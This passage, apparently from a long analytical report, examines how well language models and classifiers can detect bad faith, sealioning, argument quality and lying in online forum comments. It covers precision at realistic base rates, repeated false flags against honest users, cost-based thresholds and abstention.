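The study's examples raise a similar doubt. One reply labeled good-faith praises NBC's journalists for opposing the hiring of a former Republican official and says she belongs in jail. One labeled bad-faith answers a banker's warning about global risks with a sarcastic list that includes illegal immigration and rigged elections. Both writers are angry and may well be sincere. Two examples can't establish a political slant, but anyone reusing the prompt should check whether it leads the model to rate anger at a news outlet more harshly than anger on its behalf.

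A second project has the same conflict within a single prompt. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 182,707 public conversations on X involving Grok, the platform's chatbot. They gave Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each whole conversation and asked whether it contained trolling, with "uncertain" as a possible answer. If Gemini answered yes, a second prompt asked for a category, such as baiting, derailment or sealioning. Few other projects have asked a language model to label sealioning by name.

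The first prompt defines trolls by motive, as people who want to disrupt, and says that persistent questions are not trolling if the user is "genuinely seeking to understand". But its decision rule tells the model to answer yes if a conversation contains sarcasm or clear misinformation, so sincere people who are sarcastic or misinformed would be flagged even though they don't fit the definition. The paper's main example of provocation is two users joking about whether an AI could go on a three-day drinking binge, an exchange few moderators would act on.

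Migliarini and colleagues don't report how many conversations received each label or any human check of the labels, so the project gives little evidence of their accuracy. Most of the labels also concern behaviour towards a chatbot, and no amount of questioning can tire a chatbot out.

A human check would have been feasible. *Asking Grok* (2026) used Google's Gemma 3 model to sort requests to Grok by purpose, with categories such as debate, humour and harassment. Two research assistants labelled 500 of the same requests and replies. Measured against their labels, the model's balanced accuracy for purpose, which gives each category equal weight, averaged 77%. The assistants agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.67. However, deciding whether someone is arguing honestly is harder than telling a joke from an argument.

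### Newer models and whole threads

No published study appears to have repeated the Maryland comparison with a recent model or with whole threads, so the best available evidence comes from tests of whether models can identify rule-breaking. In *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) started with public comments in which Reddit moderators told users that they had broken a rule. They paired each offending comment with one from the same discussion that had received no such warning, then gave models the subreddit's rules and asked which one, if any, each comment broke.

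GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model, was right 57.7% of the time. Always answering "no rules broken" would have scored 50%. The model found a violation in about 28% of the comments that had received no warning. Moderators may have missed violations in some of those comments, but probably not in enough to explain most of the errors. Accuracy also varied with the type of rule: it was 69% for civility but 47% for rules about evidence, which are closer to a dispute over sources.

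Adding context improved GPT-5.2's accuracy only slightly. Including the preceding comments raised it by 1.2 percentage points, and adding the original post and labels showing who wrote what brought the total gain to 2.7 points. In one example, a commenter told another user "You must work for Dell" and called a businessman a rude name. Moderators had applied a rule against calling people paid shills, which is an accusation of bad faith. Even with the whole thread, GPT-5.2 chose the rule about respect because of the rude name.

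These results don't rule out a benefit for sealioning, where the thread contains the main evidence. PluRule also left out users' histories, which matter for recognising someone who has asked many strangers the same question.

Past decisions may be a more useful kind of context. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested two systems, Jev and Laya, that read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of a written answer. Jev generally got better at choosing the right rule when it was given similar cases that moderators had already decided. Laya often just flagged more or fewer comments, without getting better at telling which ones to flag.

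The wording of the prompt is another source of error. *The Gray Area* tested eleven prompts on Reddit moderation decisions. Some described the model as an experienced moderator and some as a generic annotator. Larger models were less sensitive to the wording. Chen and colleagues report results for only one prompt, so an operator who adapts it should test several versions on the same labelled comments before trusting any of them.

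### Precision when bad faith is rare

In the Maryland sample, 252 of ChatGPT's 275 bad-faith labels were correct, a precision of 92%. That figure depends on how common bad faith was among the replies. The formula for other settings follows from counting the flags. Out of all comments, the share that are in bad faith and flagged is the base rate times recall. The share that are in good faith and flagged is (1 − base rate) times the false positive rate. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

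precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

With a base rate of 5%, the formula gives (0.05 × 0.930) / (0.05 × 0.930 + 0.95 × 0.183), or about 21%. The table applies it to 1,000 comments, assuming ChatGPT's error rates stay the same.

| Base rate | Bad-faith comments flagged | Good-faith comments flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.3% (Maryland sample) | 635 | 58 | 92% |
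| 20% | 186 | 146 | 56% |
| 5% | 46 | 173 | 21% |
| 1% | 9 | 181 | 5% |

ChatGPT flagged 93% of bad-faith replies and 18.3% of good-faith ones, so a flag multiplies the odds of bad faith by about five. If those odds were two to one before the flag, bad faith becomes very likely, but if they were one to nineteen, the reply is still probably in good faith.

The lower rows are more realistic for many forums. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (Park, Seering and Bernstein, 2022) estimated that 4.28% of comments in Reddit's 97 most popular communities broke widely accepted norms in 2020–2021. According to *Understanding Longitudinal Behaviors of Toxic Accounts on Reddit* (2022), 0.8% of all comments on the site were toxic. Neither figure measures bad faith, which might be more common because much of it is polite. But it would have to be many times more common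 to approach the Maryland rate. The rate also varied within the Maryland sample, from 60% of replies to government agencies to 79% of replies to news outlets.

The assumption that error rates carry over could be wrong in either direction. Honest people may be less sarcastic in a friendly forum than under a news post, which would mean fewer false positives. The remaining bad faith may also be subtler, which would lower recall. Still, modest changes in these rates would leave precision far below 90%. Reaching that level at a 5% base rate with the same recall would require the system to flag only about one good-faith comment in 184, whereas ChatGPT flagged more than one in six.

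Buyers should therefore ask how a vendor chose its test comments. Researchers often add bad-faith examples because a random sample would contain too few to learn from. *Cross-National Information Attacks* (2026) reports a study of trolls in Korea in which 825 of the 1,500 comments labelled by hand came from known trolls. Such a mixture is sensible for training a model, but testing on it would greatly overstate the model's precision in an ordinary comment section.

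### Ten posts by an honest person

Error rates per comment understate the risk to people who post often. At a false positive rate of 18.3%, an honest person who writes ten posts has an 87% chance of at least one false flag (1 − 0.817^10), if errors are independent. Even if the system acted only after three flags, 27% of honest people would reach that threshold within ten posts.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, because people tend to write in the same way from one post to the next. Suppose that a quarter of honest users write in a style that the system wrongly flags 55% of the time, and that it wrongly flags the other users' posts 6% of the time. The average error rate is still about 18%. But after ten posts, 97% of the first group would have three or more flags, compared with 2% of the others. A moderator who sees three flags against one person may treat them as three separate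 pieces of evidence, when the system may have made the same mistake about that person's style each time.

*"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) found a clear example in newer models, though it tested judgments of toxicity, not good faith. Claude Haiku 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, labelled news comments that people had already rated. Among comments that most raters had called non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without a second-person word such as "you" or "your", and 51% of those with four or more. For a single human rater, the figures were 6% and 10%. Haiku called "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". Among clearly harmless replies deep in a thread, rewriting "you" in the third person reduced the share Haiku flagged from 28.4% to 19.5%, so the word itself caused some of the false flags.

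This matters for disputes about sources, because someone asking for evidence can hardly avoid addressing the other person. Showing Haiku the comment being answered slightly strengthened its tendency to find more toxicity than people did in deeper replies. When Yue had Haiku label a sample a second time, only 2.4% of the labels changed, so asking it again would still misread most of the people it misread the first time.

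High overall agreement can hide errors of this kind. Yue proves that a labeller with a kappa of 0.9 can still wrongly show toxicity rising or falling as threads get deeper. Kappa doesn't show whom the mistakes affect, so an audit also needs to count false flags per person and compare groups of writers whom the system might misread.

### Choosing a threshold from the costs

A yes-or-no prompt has a threshold built in, but the operator doesn't know where it is. When Yue asked the Claude models to choose a category, Haiku called 22% of comments toxic and the larger Sonnet 5.5 called 27% toxic, but a majority of raters did so for only 7.6%. Asking for a score instead lets the operator choose the threshold, which should depend on how much harm each kind of mistake does.

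Let *p* be the probability that a comment is in bad faith, *F* the cost of a false accusation and *M* the cost of missing a bad-faith comment. Flagging has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because it does harm only if the author is honest. Leaving the comment alone has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Flagging is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false accusation and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false accusation is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 10/11, or about 0.91. How bad each mistake is depends on what a flag does. Moving a reply down a thread harms an honest author less than a ban does, so its threshold can be lower.

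Human review adds a third option. Suppose a miss has a loss of 2, a false accusation 20 and a review 1, and that reviewers are always right, although real reviewers make mistakes. Leaving the comment alone has the lowest expected loss when *p* is below 0.5, and automatic flagging does when *p* is above 0.95. Between those values, a person should decide.

With these costs, a bad-faith label from the Maryland prompt would not justify an automatic flag at any base rate in the table. In a comment section like the one in the study, a bad-faith label from ChatGPT has a 92% chance of being correct, so the comment should go to a moderator. In a forum where 5% of comments are in bad faith, the same label has a 21% chance of being correct, and ignoring it has an expected cost of 0.42 units, which is less than the cost of a review. ChatGPT's good-faith labels are more useful in that forum, since fewer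 than one in 200 of the comments given that label would be in bad faith.

In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) applied a similar calculation to harmful content. They trained a small second model to predict when a language model's answer was wrong, and sent the doubtful answers to human reviewers. For GPT-4o mini, an older OpenAI model, accepting every answer on one test set cost an estimated $127. Using the second model to send 16% of cases to reviewers reduced this to $38. The best of three simpler measures of uncertainty sent 37% to reviewers and cost $132, more than using no reviewers.

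Most of the researchers work for a company, Zefr, and their cost figures reflect a business's interests. They estimated the cost of a mistake from the customers lost because of undetected errors, and set it at only about one and a half times the cost of a review. This estimate includes the harm to someone wrongly accused only if the business loses customers as a result. A forum that cares about honest users has to make its own estimate of that harm, and even a rough one is better than leaving it out.

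All of these calculations require calibrated scores. When a calibrated system gives comments a 0.9 probability of bad faith, about 90% of them are in bad faith. Bachar and colleagues note that language models are often poorly calibrated when they state their confidence in words. In their tests, asking for step-by-step reasoning made the models more confident without improving calibration. Operators therefore need to check the scores against a sample of labelled comments from their own forum in which bad faith is about as common as it is in normal use.

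Moving the threshold also won't correct a bias in the scores. Yue compared seven language models, limiting each to as many flags as the human labels contained. Each model was still 3.3 to 5.1 times as likely to flag a non-toxic comment that used "you" or a similar word at least four times as one that never did. A stricter threshold reduces the number of false accusations, but the same kind of writer may still receive most of them.

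### When the system should answer "cannot tell"

A single "Do you have a source for that?" contains almost no information about motive, but the Maryland prompt would still require the model to give a verdict. A better prompt would allow "cannot tell" when the model lacks the rest of the thread, or when the comment would read the same whether the person was honest or dishonest. The system should also abstain when people who see the same material disagree. In the Maryland study, the third coder's vote turned about 49 disputed replies into firm labels, and a careful system might have left many undecided.

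Bachar and colleagues let their models give two inconclusive answers. "Inconclusive evidence" means that something is missing, and "inconclusive definition" means that the policy doesn't clearly cover the case. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Reading more of the thread may show whether someone has ignored an answer, but it won't settle whether a newspaper article counts as a source if the forum has no rule about it.

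An operator can also make a system abstain when its confidence is low. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested six models on harmful content. When each model answered only the half of the cases on which it was most confident, the best model's error rate fell from 13.6% to 4.4%. The worst model's fell from 46.4% but was still 33.2%. Mazzoni and Failla likewise found that Jev's confidence could help decide which cases people should review, but Laya's was less useful for finding errors.

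The operator should choose the confidence cut-off by testing. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method for question answering that a forum could adapt. The operator sets aside labelled cases and measures the error rate among the answers that each possible cut-off would accept. From each measured rate, the operator calculates an upper limit on the true error rate, allowing for chance in the sample. The system then uses the most permissive cut-off whose upper limit stays below the chosen maximum error rate.

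When a system judges bad faith, the error rate that matters most is the share of its accusations that are wrong. To be 95% confident that this share is below 1%, an operator who fixed one cut-off in advance would need to see about 300 accusations in a row prove correct. Comparing several cut-offs takes more. If 5% of comments are in bad faith, collecting 300 true cases means labelling about 6,000 randomly chosen comments, even if the system catches every case.

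Abstaining when confidence is low does little for people whose style the system confidently misreads. Protecting them depends on what evidence the system requires. A forum could allow the bad-faith label only when the model can cite an earlier answer that addressed the question and a later comment that ignored it. Without both, the model would answer "cannot tell", and the third request for a source would stay up, with no mark against the person who made it.

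## Scoring the argument instead of the motive

A moderator who cannot tell why someone keeps asking for a source can still judge what that person has written. Argument quality means how well an argument is reasoned, expressed and suited to the discussion, whatever its author's motive. A system can score quality without labelling anyone dishonest. But the score does not measure good faith, so a sealion, who feigns sincere curiosity to wear others down, can score higher than the many honest people who argue badly.

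*Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) uses the standard division of argument quality into three parts. Logical quality depends on whether the premises are believable, are relevant to the conclusion and give it enough support. Rhetorical quality is the power to persuade an audience through credibility, emotion, clarity, tone and order. Dialectical quality is how much an argument helps resolve the disagreement, for example by answering objections. In the thread about speed limits, a user might cite a good study of road deaths when somebody has asked what the new signs will cost. That comment would be logically strong but dialectically weak.

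### Fourteen labels for inappropriate arguments

*Modeling Appropriate Language in Argumentation* (Ziegenbein, Lange and colleagues, 2023) presents a scheme for classifying arguments that do not belong in a serious discussion. It has 14 labels: one for inappropriateness overall, four for broad reasons and nine for specific faults. Three native English speakers applied it to 2,191 arguments from debate sites, question-and-answer forums and reviews. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, which works much like kappa but allows more than two raters.

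| Broad reason | Specific faults, with alpha |
|---|---|
| Toxic emotions | Excessive intensity (0.27), emotional deception (0.36) |
| Missing commitment | Missing seriousness (0.51), missing openness (0.11) |
| Missing intelligibility | Unclear meaning (0.16), missing relevance (0.19), confusing reasoning (0.16) |
| Other reasons | Serious spelling or grammar errors (0.31), unclassified (0.00) |

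Three of these faults still involve motive. Emotional deception means using emotions as "deceptive tricks to win, derail, or end the discussion". Missing seriousness includes trolling. Missing openness means showing unwillingness to consider opposing arguments and rejecting them out of hand, which is half of what bad faith means in this context.

The annotators agreed better on missing seriousness than on any other specific fault, but their agreement on missing openness was barely above chance. The published labels don't show this, because an argument received a label if even one annotator chose it. By that rule, missing openness was the most common specific fault, with 658 arguments. But the three annotators were unanimous about it on only 71% of all arguments, and for nearly all of those, none of them had chosen the label. All three can have chosen it for at most about 35 of the 658.

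The seriousness label was most closely associated with an earlier set of complaints about humour, sarcasm and language problems. The annotators' better agreement on it may therefore reflect agreement about who was joking rather than skill at spotting trolls.

Ziegenbein and colleagues also trained a classifier on the labels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.69, against 0.75 for a single annotator. For missing openness it scored 0.72, slightly better than the average annotator's 0.70, but a version trained on the same words in random order scored 0.68. Since nobody can tell from scrambled text whether a writer considered the other side's arguments, the classifier seems to have learned mostly which words go with the label.

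### Personal attacks and accusations of bad argument

Personal attacks are easier to recognise. In *Before Name-calling*, Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2018) studied r/changemyview, including comments that its moderators had deleted. They trained a classifier to detect ad hominem arguments, which target the opponent instead of the opponent's case. It was right 81% of the time on a test set in which half the comments were attacks. Crowd workers matched the moderators' labels 87.8% of the time.

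On the forum itself, only 0.2% of posts were attacks. If the classifier recognised 81% of attacks and 81% of other posts, fewer than one in 100 of its flags would be correct. The researchers had chosen harmless test comments that resembled the attacks, so ordinary posts might be easier to classify. But for half its flags to be correct, the classifier could still flag only about one in 600 harmless posts.

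Such a detector can also penalise the wrong person in a sealioning dispute. Habernal and colleagues found that attacks included accusations of trolling, lying and not knowing how to debate. A user who finally calls a polite sealion a troll has made the only personal attack in the exchange.

The same study looked for warning signs before an attack. In exchanges between two people, the researchers compared the three comments before an attack with the three comments before a delta, the forum's award for changing someone's view. A second model told the two apart 72% of the time. The researchers then read the words it had weighted most heavily. Signs of a thread that turned hostile included accusing someone of fallacies or bad argument, accusing them of not reading, and pointing out missing evidence. One of the examples begins "Please provide statistics".

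This is a reason for caution about showing users a fallacy detector's output, since accusations like "that's a strawman" are a warning sign. But the study does not establish that such accusations cause hostility. People may make them because a discussion is already going badly, and the threads used for comparison, which ended in a changed mind, are unusually friendly. The model also raised false alarms over topic words such as "abortion", plain disagreement, and expressions of interest that could have been sarcastic. About two-thirds of the people who made attacks had not previously written in the thread, so they had no earlier comments there that could have given warning.

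Newer work uses language models to find fallacies and related tactics. In *Old but Gold*, Bassi, Marino and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini look for 13 divisive techniques in YouTube comments about immigration. It reached an F1 of about 0.70 on a sample checked by people. They then used the results to help classify replies as constructive or destructive. Small trained classifiers were better at classifying the replies than the four language models tested. The two human annotators agreed at a kappa of only 0.37. Motive may be part of the difficulty here too, because the theory behind the labels defines destructive conflict as aiming to damage an opponent.

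### Measuring deliberation

Political scientists have their own measures of whether a discussion is going well. The best known is the Discourse Quality Index, created in 2003 for parliamentary debates. *From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026) lists the index's seven categories. One covers participation. Two cover how fully speakers justify their positions and what kind of reasons they give, such as the common good or a group's interests. Three cover respect for social groups, for other people's demands and for counterarguments. The last, constructive politics, covers the search for compromise.

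The index leaves clarifying questions out of the score. "Do you have a source for that?" would count neither for nor against the person asking, even if they asked it three times. That protects someone who honestly wants the source, but it also means the index can't detect sealioning.

Many researchers add reciprocity, or engagement with what others have said. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of social media comments, counts a comment as reciprocal if it stays on topic and engages with earlier comments. Personal attacks and rhetorical questions that hinder argument count against it. Judging rhetorical questions still involves motive, because whether a question is rhetorical depends on whether the asker wants an answer.

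*Natural Language Processing for Discussion Platforms* (Behrendt, 2026) describes AQuA, a system that combines 20 indicators into one score for each comment. Experts labelled comments for each indicator, and crowd workers said whether comments seemed deliberative. AQuA gives more weight to indicators that more closely matched the crowd workers' impressions. It keeps the 20 separate results, so a moderator can see why a comment scored badly. In a test on one set of discussions, length alone did not explain high scores. But the weights reflect what ordinary readers think good discussion looks like, including any prejudices they have about style.

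Perspective, a free service from Google's Jigsaw unit, is best known for its toxicity scores, which have well-documented problems with dialect. It also has experimental scores for constructive qualities, including reasoning, curiosity and nuance. These let a forum look for good comments as well as bad ones, though sealions could game a curiosity score because they word their questions to look curious. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will run only until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users move to a replacement. Forums that depend on it will have to find a new supplier and set new thresholds.

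### Language models as quality raters

Recent models can apply these measures without special training. They agree fairly well about manners but much less about reasoning. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate Korean-language debates between AI agents. Two of the researchers rated 105 of the same contributions without seeing the models' scores. The table shows agreement on those contributions as weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses.

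| | Between the two models | Between the two people | Between a person and a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.25 to 0.70 |
| Reciprocity | 0.80 | 0.28 | 0.27 to 0.59 |
| Common good | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.15 to 0.23 |
| Justification | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.03 to 0.32 |

Shizgal and colleagues found a similar pattern when six models rated 100 committee meetings of the Israeli parliament. Alpha was 0.79 for a category covering respect and civility but only 0.08 for the original index's level of justification.

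People also struggle to agree on which of two arguments is better. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two experts compared pairs of legal arguments and agreed on 100 of 180 (56%). In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), pairs of ordinary readers also agreed 56% of the time about which argument was more persuasive. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement. A model matched the readers' majority choice 72% of the time, so it had learned something about what readers find persuasive, though not necessarily about sound reasoning.

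Ocampo and colleagues tested 12 older open-weight models on 13,952 comparisons between arguments. The best model gave the same answer as a crowd worker 53% of the time, while always choosing the first argument would have scored 47%. Only one person had judged each pair, so nobody knows how often a second person would have agreed with the first.

The highest agreement with experts, 82%, comes from an easier task. Shizgal and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-6-luna whether each of 50 short exchanges was good or bad deliberation overall. They had already excluded every exchange on which the experts disagreed, but a working forum would have to deal with such difficult cases too.

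An operator also cannot settle the matter by asking several models and trusting their consensus. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) reports a study in which five models and three people assigned categories to messages. The models generally agreed with each other more than with the people, which suggests that they share habits of interpretation. These habits could include a preference for long, polished or confident writing.

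The evidence on those preferences is mostly indirect. In *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), models grading academic English by second-language writers came closer to human graders on grammar, vocabulary and the choice and citation of sources than on other criteria. A quality score may therefore be most reliable for the features that are least informative about whether an argument is sound. The evidence of other biases is clearer. Two of the models in Ocampo and colleagues' study tended to choose whichever argument came second. In Jang and colleagues' study, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol gave its own debates 2.75 out of 3 for justification, while the two other models gave them 1.95.

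A buyer can test the system for bias toward style with 50 comments from the forum. For each comment, the buyer writes a longer version, a more polished version and a more confident version, all giving the same reasons. If these versions score higher for logic than the originals, the system is rewarding style.

Even an accurate quality score would not measure openness to reasons. Jang and colleagues compared debates in which 47% of the AI agents changed sides with debates in which none did. The agents in the second group kept their positions mostly because the researchers had reminded them what those positions were. The debates where no agent switched scored higher for respect (1.95 against 1.25 out of 2) and reciprocity (0.96 against 0.85 out of 1), and about the same for justification. Agents are not people, but the result shows that a discussion can score well when nobody is open to persuasion.

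### A blunt comment and a courteous one

Suppose someone in the speed-limit thread cites a study showing that a 20 mph limit reduced deaths. Another user replies:

"Nonsense. In your study people were driving at 35 before the change. Here they already do 21, so a limit of 20 will hardly slow anyone down."

The first user answers:

"Thank you so much for raising this. Road safety matters to the whole community, and I think we all benefit when we listen to each other."

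The first comment is rude but makes a relevant objection, assuming its figures are right. The second is charming and does not answer it. Under the scales that Jang and colleagues used, a careful rater might score them like this:

| | Blunt comment | Courteous comment |
|---|---|---|
| Justification (0–3) | 2: one complete reason | 0: no reason |
| Common good (0–2) | 1: neutral | 2: appeals to the community |
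| Respect (0–2) | 0: dismissive | 2: explicitly respectful |
| Reciprocity (0–1) | 1: answers a specific point | 0: avoids the point |
| Total (0–8) | 4 | 4 |

The totals are equal, but if a rater counts "Thank you so much for raising this" as engagement, the evasive comment scores five points and the other scores four. The original index has no standard rule for combining its categories, so whoever adds them up decides how much politeness can compensate for a missing reason.

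Keeping the scores separate would be better. A moderator could then remind the second user of the unanswered objection and ask the first to drop the "Nonsense". But raters agree least about justification, one of the two categories that expose the evasion, and much more about respect, on which the evasive comment scores better.

### Whose norms count as quality?

In *AI Within Online Discussions*, Carstens and Friess (2024) argue that such tools treat one group's norms of discussion as neutral. They draw on the political theorists Iris Marion Young and Lynn Sanders. Young associated the ideal of calm, rational debate with the "speech culture of white middle-class men". People with more education have had more practice at formal argument, so a score for justification may partly measure schooling. Software that searches for claims and premises often discards stories and questions, although people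 can argue by telling a story. Politeness rules may also silence people who have few ways to get attention other than disruption.

Better training data would not answer this objection, because a system could apply the same standard to everyone without error and still favour those who grew up with it. Carstens and Friess add that people who see only one style rewarded may censor themselves or stop contributing.

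Defenders of quality scores can reply that people can at least check claims about conduct against the text. Someone told "you did not answer the objection about current speeds" can quote the sentence that answered it, and a moderator can check whether it did. This is why the Discourse Quality Index was designed to rely on observable phenomena.

This reply works well against false accusations of dishonesty. It does less to answer Carstens and Friess, because a swear word is easy to observe and the question is whether it should count. Some parts of quality are also hard to check, as the poor agreement on justification shows.

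However, forums can choose their norms openly and change them. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) used GPT-4 to score justification by whether a statement included examples or anecdotes. By that standard, a resident's story about nearly being hit outside the school would count as support for a lower speed limit. A vivid story can be unrepresentative, but users can see that the forum counts stories as support and argue about whether it should.

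Letting a model choose the measures is riskier. Shizgal and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro read ten parliamentary transcripts and propose its own categories. Average agreement among the six rating models rose from an alpha of 0.40 with the original index to between 0.57 and 0.58 with the new categories. But these included "procedural decorum" and "emotional regulation", which are close to the norms that Young criticised. Decorum had the highest agreement, at 0.83, so a forum that chose its measures by agreement alone would score people on their manners.

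## Checking whether the model reads intent or reacts to cues

Quality scores don't measure motive, but some operators will still want a system that judges it. Such a system may respond to what a person is trying to do, or only to cues that tend to go with honesty, such as a polite tone. Researchers have barely tested which it does when judging good faith. They have tested this for lying, which is similar but differs in important ways. A sealion who asks "Do you have a source for that?" gives the false impression of wanting to read the source without making a false statement. People can also argue for a view they reject without lying. Vrij (2026) points out in *Assessing lying about opinions* that people who play devil's advocate on request are telling the truth, because they don't pretend to hold the view.

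### How well people detect lies

People are poor at detecting lies. *Accuracy of deception judgments* (2006), which combines results from 24,483 judges, found that people without training or special aids classify 54% of statements correctly, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. If half the statements were true, they would have believed about 57% of them. Researchers use "truth bias" to mean a tendency to believe people whether or not they are honest, and "lie bias" to mean the opposite tendency.

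Newer results are similar. In *Autism and detecting verbal truth and lies*, Dando, Buchanan and Maras (2026) showed 394 adults, about half of them autistic, one interview each. Half the participants saw someone lying. Overall, participants believed the speaker 67% of the time and were right 52% of the time. Dando and colleagues also note that people tend to overestimate their ability to spot lies, and that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. A moderator who feels sure that someone is a troll may therefore be no more likely to be right than one who is unsure.

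### One model, two opposite biases

AI models can have either bias. *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) reports 12 studies in which Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judged whether people in video or audio recordings were lying. In one study, according to *Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), the model recognised 85.8% of lies but only 19.5% of truths. It caught most liars because it called most people liars, including about four in five honest people. With equal numbers of lies and truths, its accuracy would have been about 53%.

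The bias reversed when people talked about their friends. The model classified 71.7% of these statements as truthful and was correct on 57.7% of them, its best result. In interviews about cheating, it classified more than three-quarters of the speakers as liars.

A lie bias causes the most errors where most people are honest. On a set of interviews that people judge with over 70% accuracy, the model's accuracy fell to 15.9% when the proportion of liars was realistic. If 5% of a forum's comments were in bad faith and a system had the error rates that Higley reports, only 5.3% of its flags would be correct. A flagged comment would be barely more likely to be in bad faith than one picked at random. Moderators might still act on the flags, since AI advice can make people more willing to accuse others.

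### How the question changes the answer

Language models have mostly been too trusting when judging written statements. In *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, Markowitz and Hancock (2024) found that people judged 59% to 64% of statements truthful, depending on the question, while early models judged 67% to 99% truthful.

In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) tested eight later models on 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake. They compared ordinary models with "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. The neutral prompt asked whether the writer was lying or telling the truth. A second prompt began with a warning that the text might be deceptive or truthful, and a third stated that half the reviews were deceptive. The table shows the share of reviews that each of the six main models judged truthful.

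| Model | Type | Neutral prompt | Warning | Told that half are deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Ordinary | 94.5% | 93.0% | 85.0% |
| o3 | Reasoning | 57.5% | 49.5% | 56.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ordinary | 79.5% | 65.5% | 55.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Reasoning | 66.5% | 29.0% | 39.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Ordinary | 60.0% | 53.5% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Reasoning | 92.5% | 69.0% | 74.5% |

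On average, the reasoning models judged 59% of reviews truthful and the ordinary models 71%. But with every prompt, DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, judged more reviews truthful than DeepSeek V3 did, so choosing a reasoning model doesn't guarantee a lower rate.

The warning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet much more suspicious, and its accuracy fell from 69.5% to 59.5%. The same warning raised o3's accuracy from 67% to 74.5%, so operators can't assume that a prompt that improves one model will improve another.

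Barkett and colleagues interpret a strong truth bias as a sign of sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users. That seems doubtful here, because the user had expressed no opinion about the reviews. A simpler explanation is that some models answer "truthful" when they have little evidence.

The Gemini studies and the hotel-review study used different models and materials, so comparing them can't show why one model was suspicious and others were trusting. But each study also compared results within a single model. Gemini's bias changed with the setting, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's changed with the wording even though the reviews stayed the same. So changing the setting or the wording can move a model's default between suspicion and trust.

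All of these models are now old. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026), the newest comparison of several models, includes Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash alongside the older GPT-4o and Llama 3. The models judged 700 statements from hotel reviews, descriptions of friends, court trials and interviews about cheating. They judged each statement several times, following instructions based on seven theories of deception.

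The theories had little effect on accuracy, which ranged from 50.9% to 58.8%, but a large effect on how often the models judged statements truthful. The models judged 32.2% of statements truthful when their instructions were based on the verifiability approach, which holds that honest people give details that someone could check. The figure was 88.1% with instructions based on truth-default theory, which holds that people are mostly honest and that listeners assume so. Giving the models passages from the theories' literature left average accuracy at about 54.5%. Markowitz and Levine write in the 2026 paper that a theory gave the models a decision rule for cases where the text revealed little.

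Such a rule can look like skill if it suits the base rate. In one set of interviews about cheating, 94 of the 112 speakers were honest, so believing everyone would have given the right answer 84% of the time. Without the extra passages, the models were right 74% of the time when following truth-default theory and 32% when following the verifiability approach.

The same could happen with a prompt about bad faith. An instruction such as "watch for users who keep asking for evidence" may lead a model to treat everyone who asks for evidence as suspect, without helping it recognise the people who ask for it but don't want it.

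### Could a better lie detector solve this?

Classifiers trained specifically to detect lies do better. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, combined results from 3,653 text-based models and found an average accuracy of 74.4% when lies and truths were equally common. Large language models, mostly used through prompting, did slightly worse than simpler statistical methods. The review's literature searches ended in March 2025, so it doesn't show what the latest models can do.

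Most of these tests were also easier than moderating a forum. Testing on independent data lowered accuracy by an average of 4.7 percentage points, but only 24% of the models in the full review were tested this way. The accuracy of some earlier classifiers fell to chance on a different kind of lie. The classifiers also made poor use of base rates. When 90% of statements belonged to one category, predicted accuracy was 83.6%, lower than the 90% from always choosing that category.

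The labels are also a problem, since only 36 of the 289 reports used tasks in which researchers could fully verify who was lying. Loconte and colleagues put labels based on human impressions in their least reliable category. Most existing labels for good faith, including those in the Maryland study of Twitter/X replies, fall into that category.

A test can mislead even when it is known which texts are lies. Both language-model studies took their hotel reviews from a collection in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers. A system could score well by recognising differences between these two groups of writers that have nothing to do with lying.

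*Lie detection and language models*, a pseudonymous blog post (Philosophy bear, 2026), reports that current models reached up to 94% accuracy on statements about liked and disliked acquaintances when given enough information. Markowitz and Levine's models had done little better than chance on the same collection. So 54% is not a fixed limit for AI, and the amount of information a model receives seems to matter a great deal.

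In this collection, though, each of 80 speakers described someone they liked and someone they disliked, once honestly and once dishonestly. Moderators may have years of a user's posts, but they rarely have a sample they know to be insincere. The speakers also lied about their feelings rather than hiding a purpose, as a sealion does. A forum would need to test whether the result applies to its own users.

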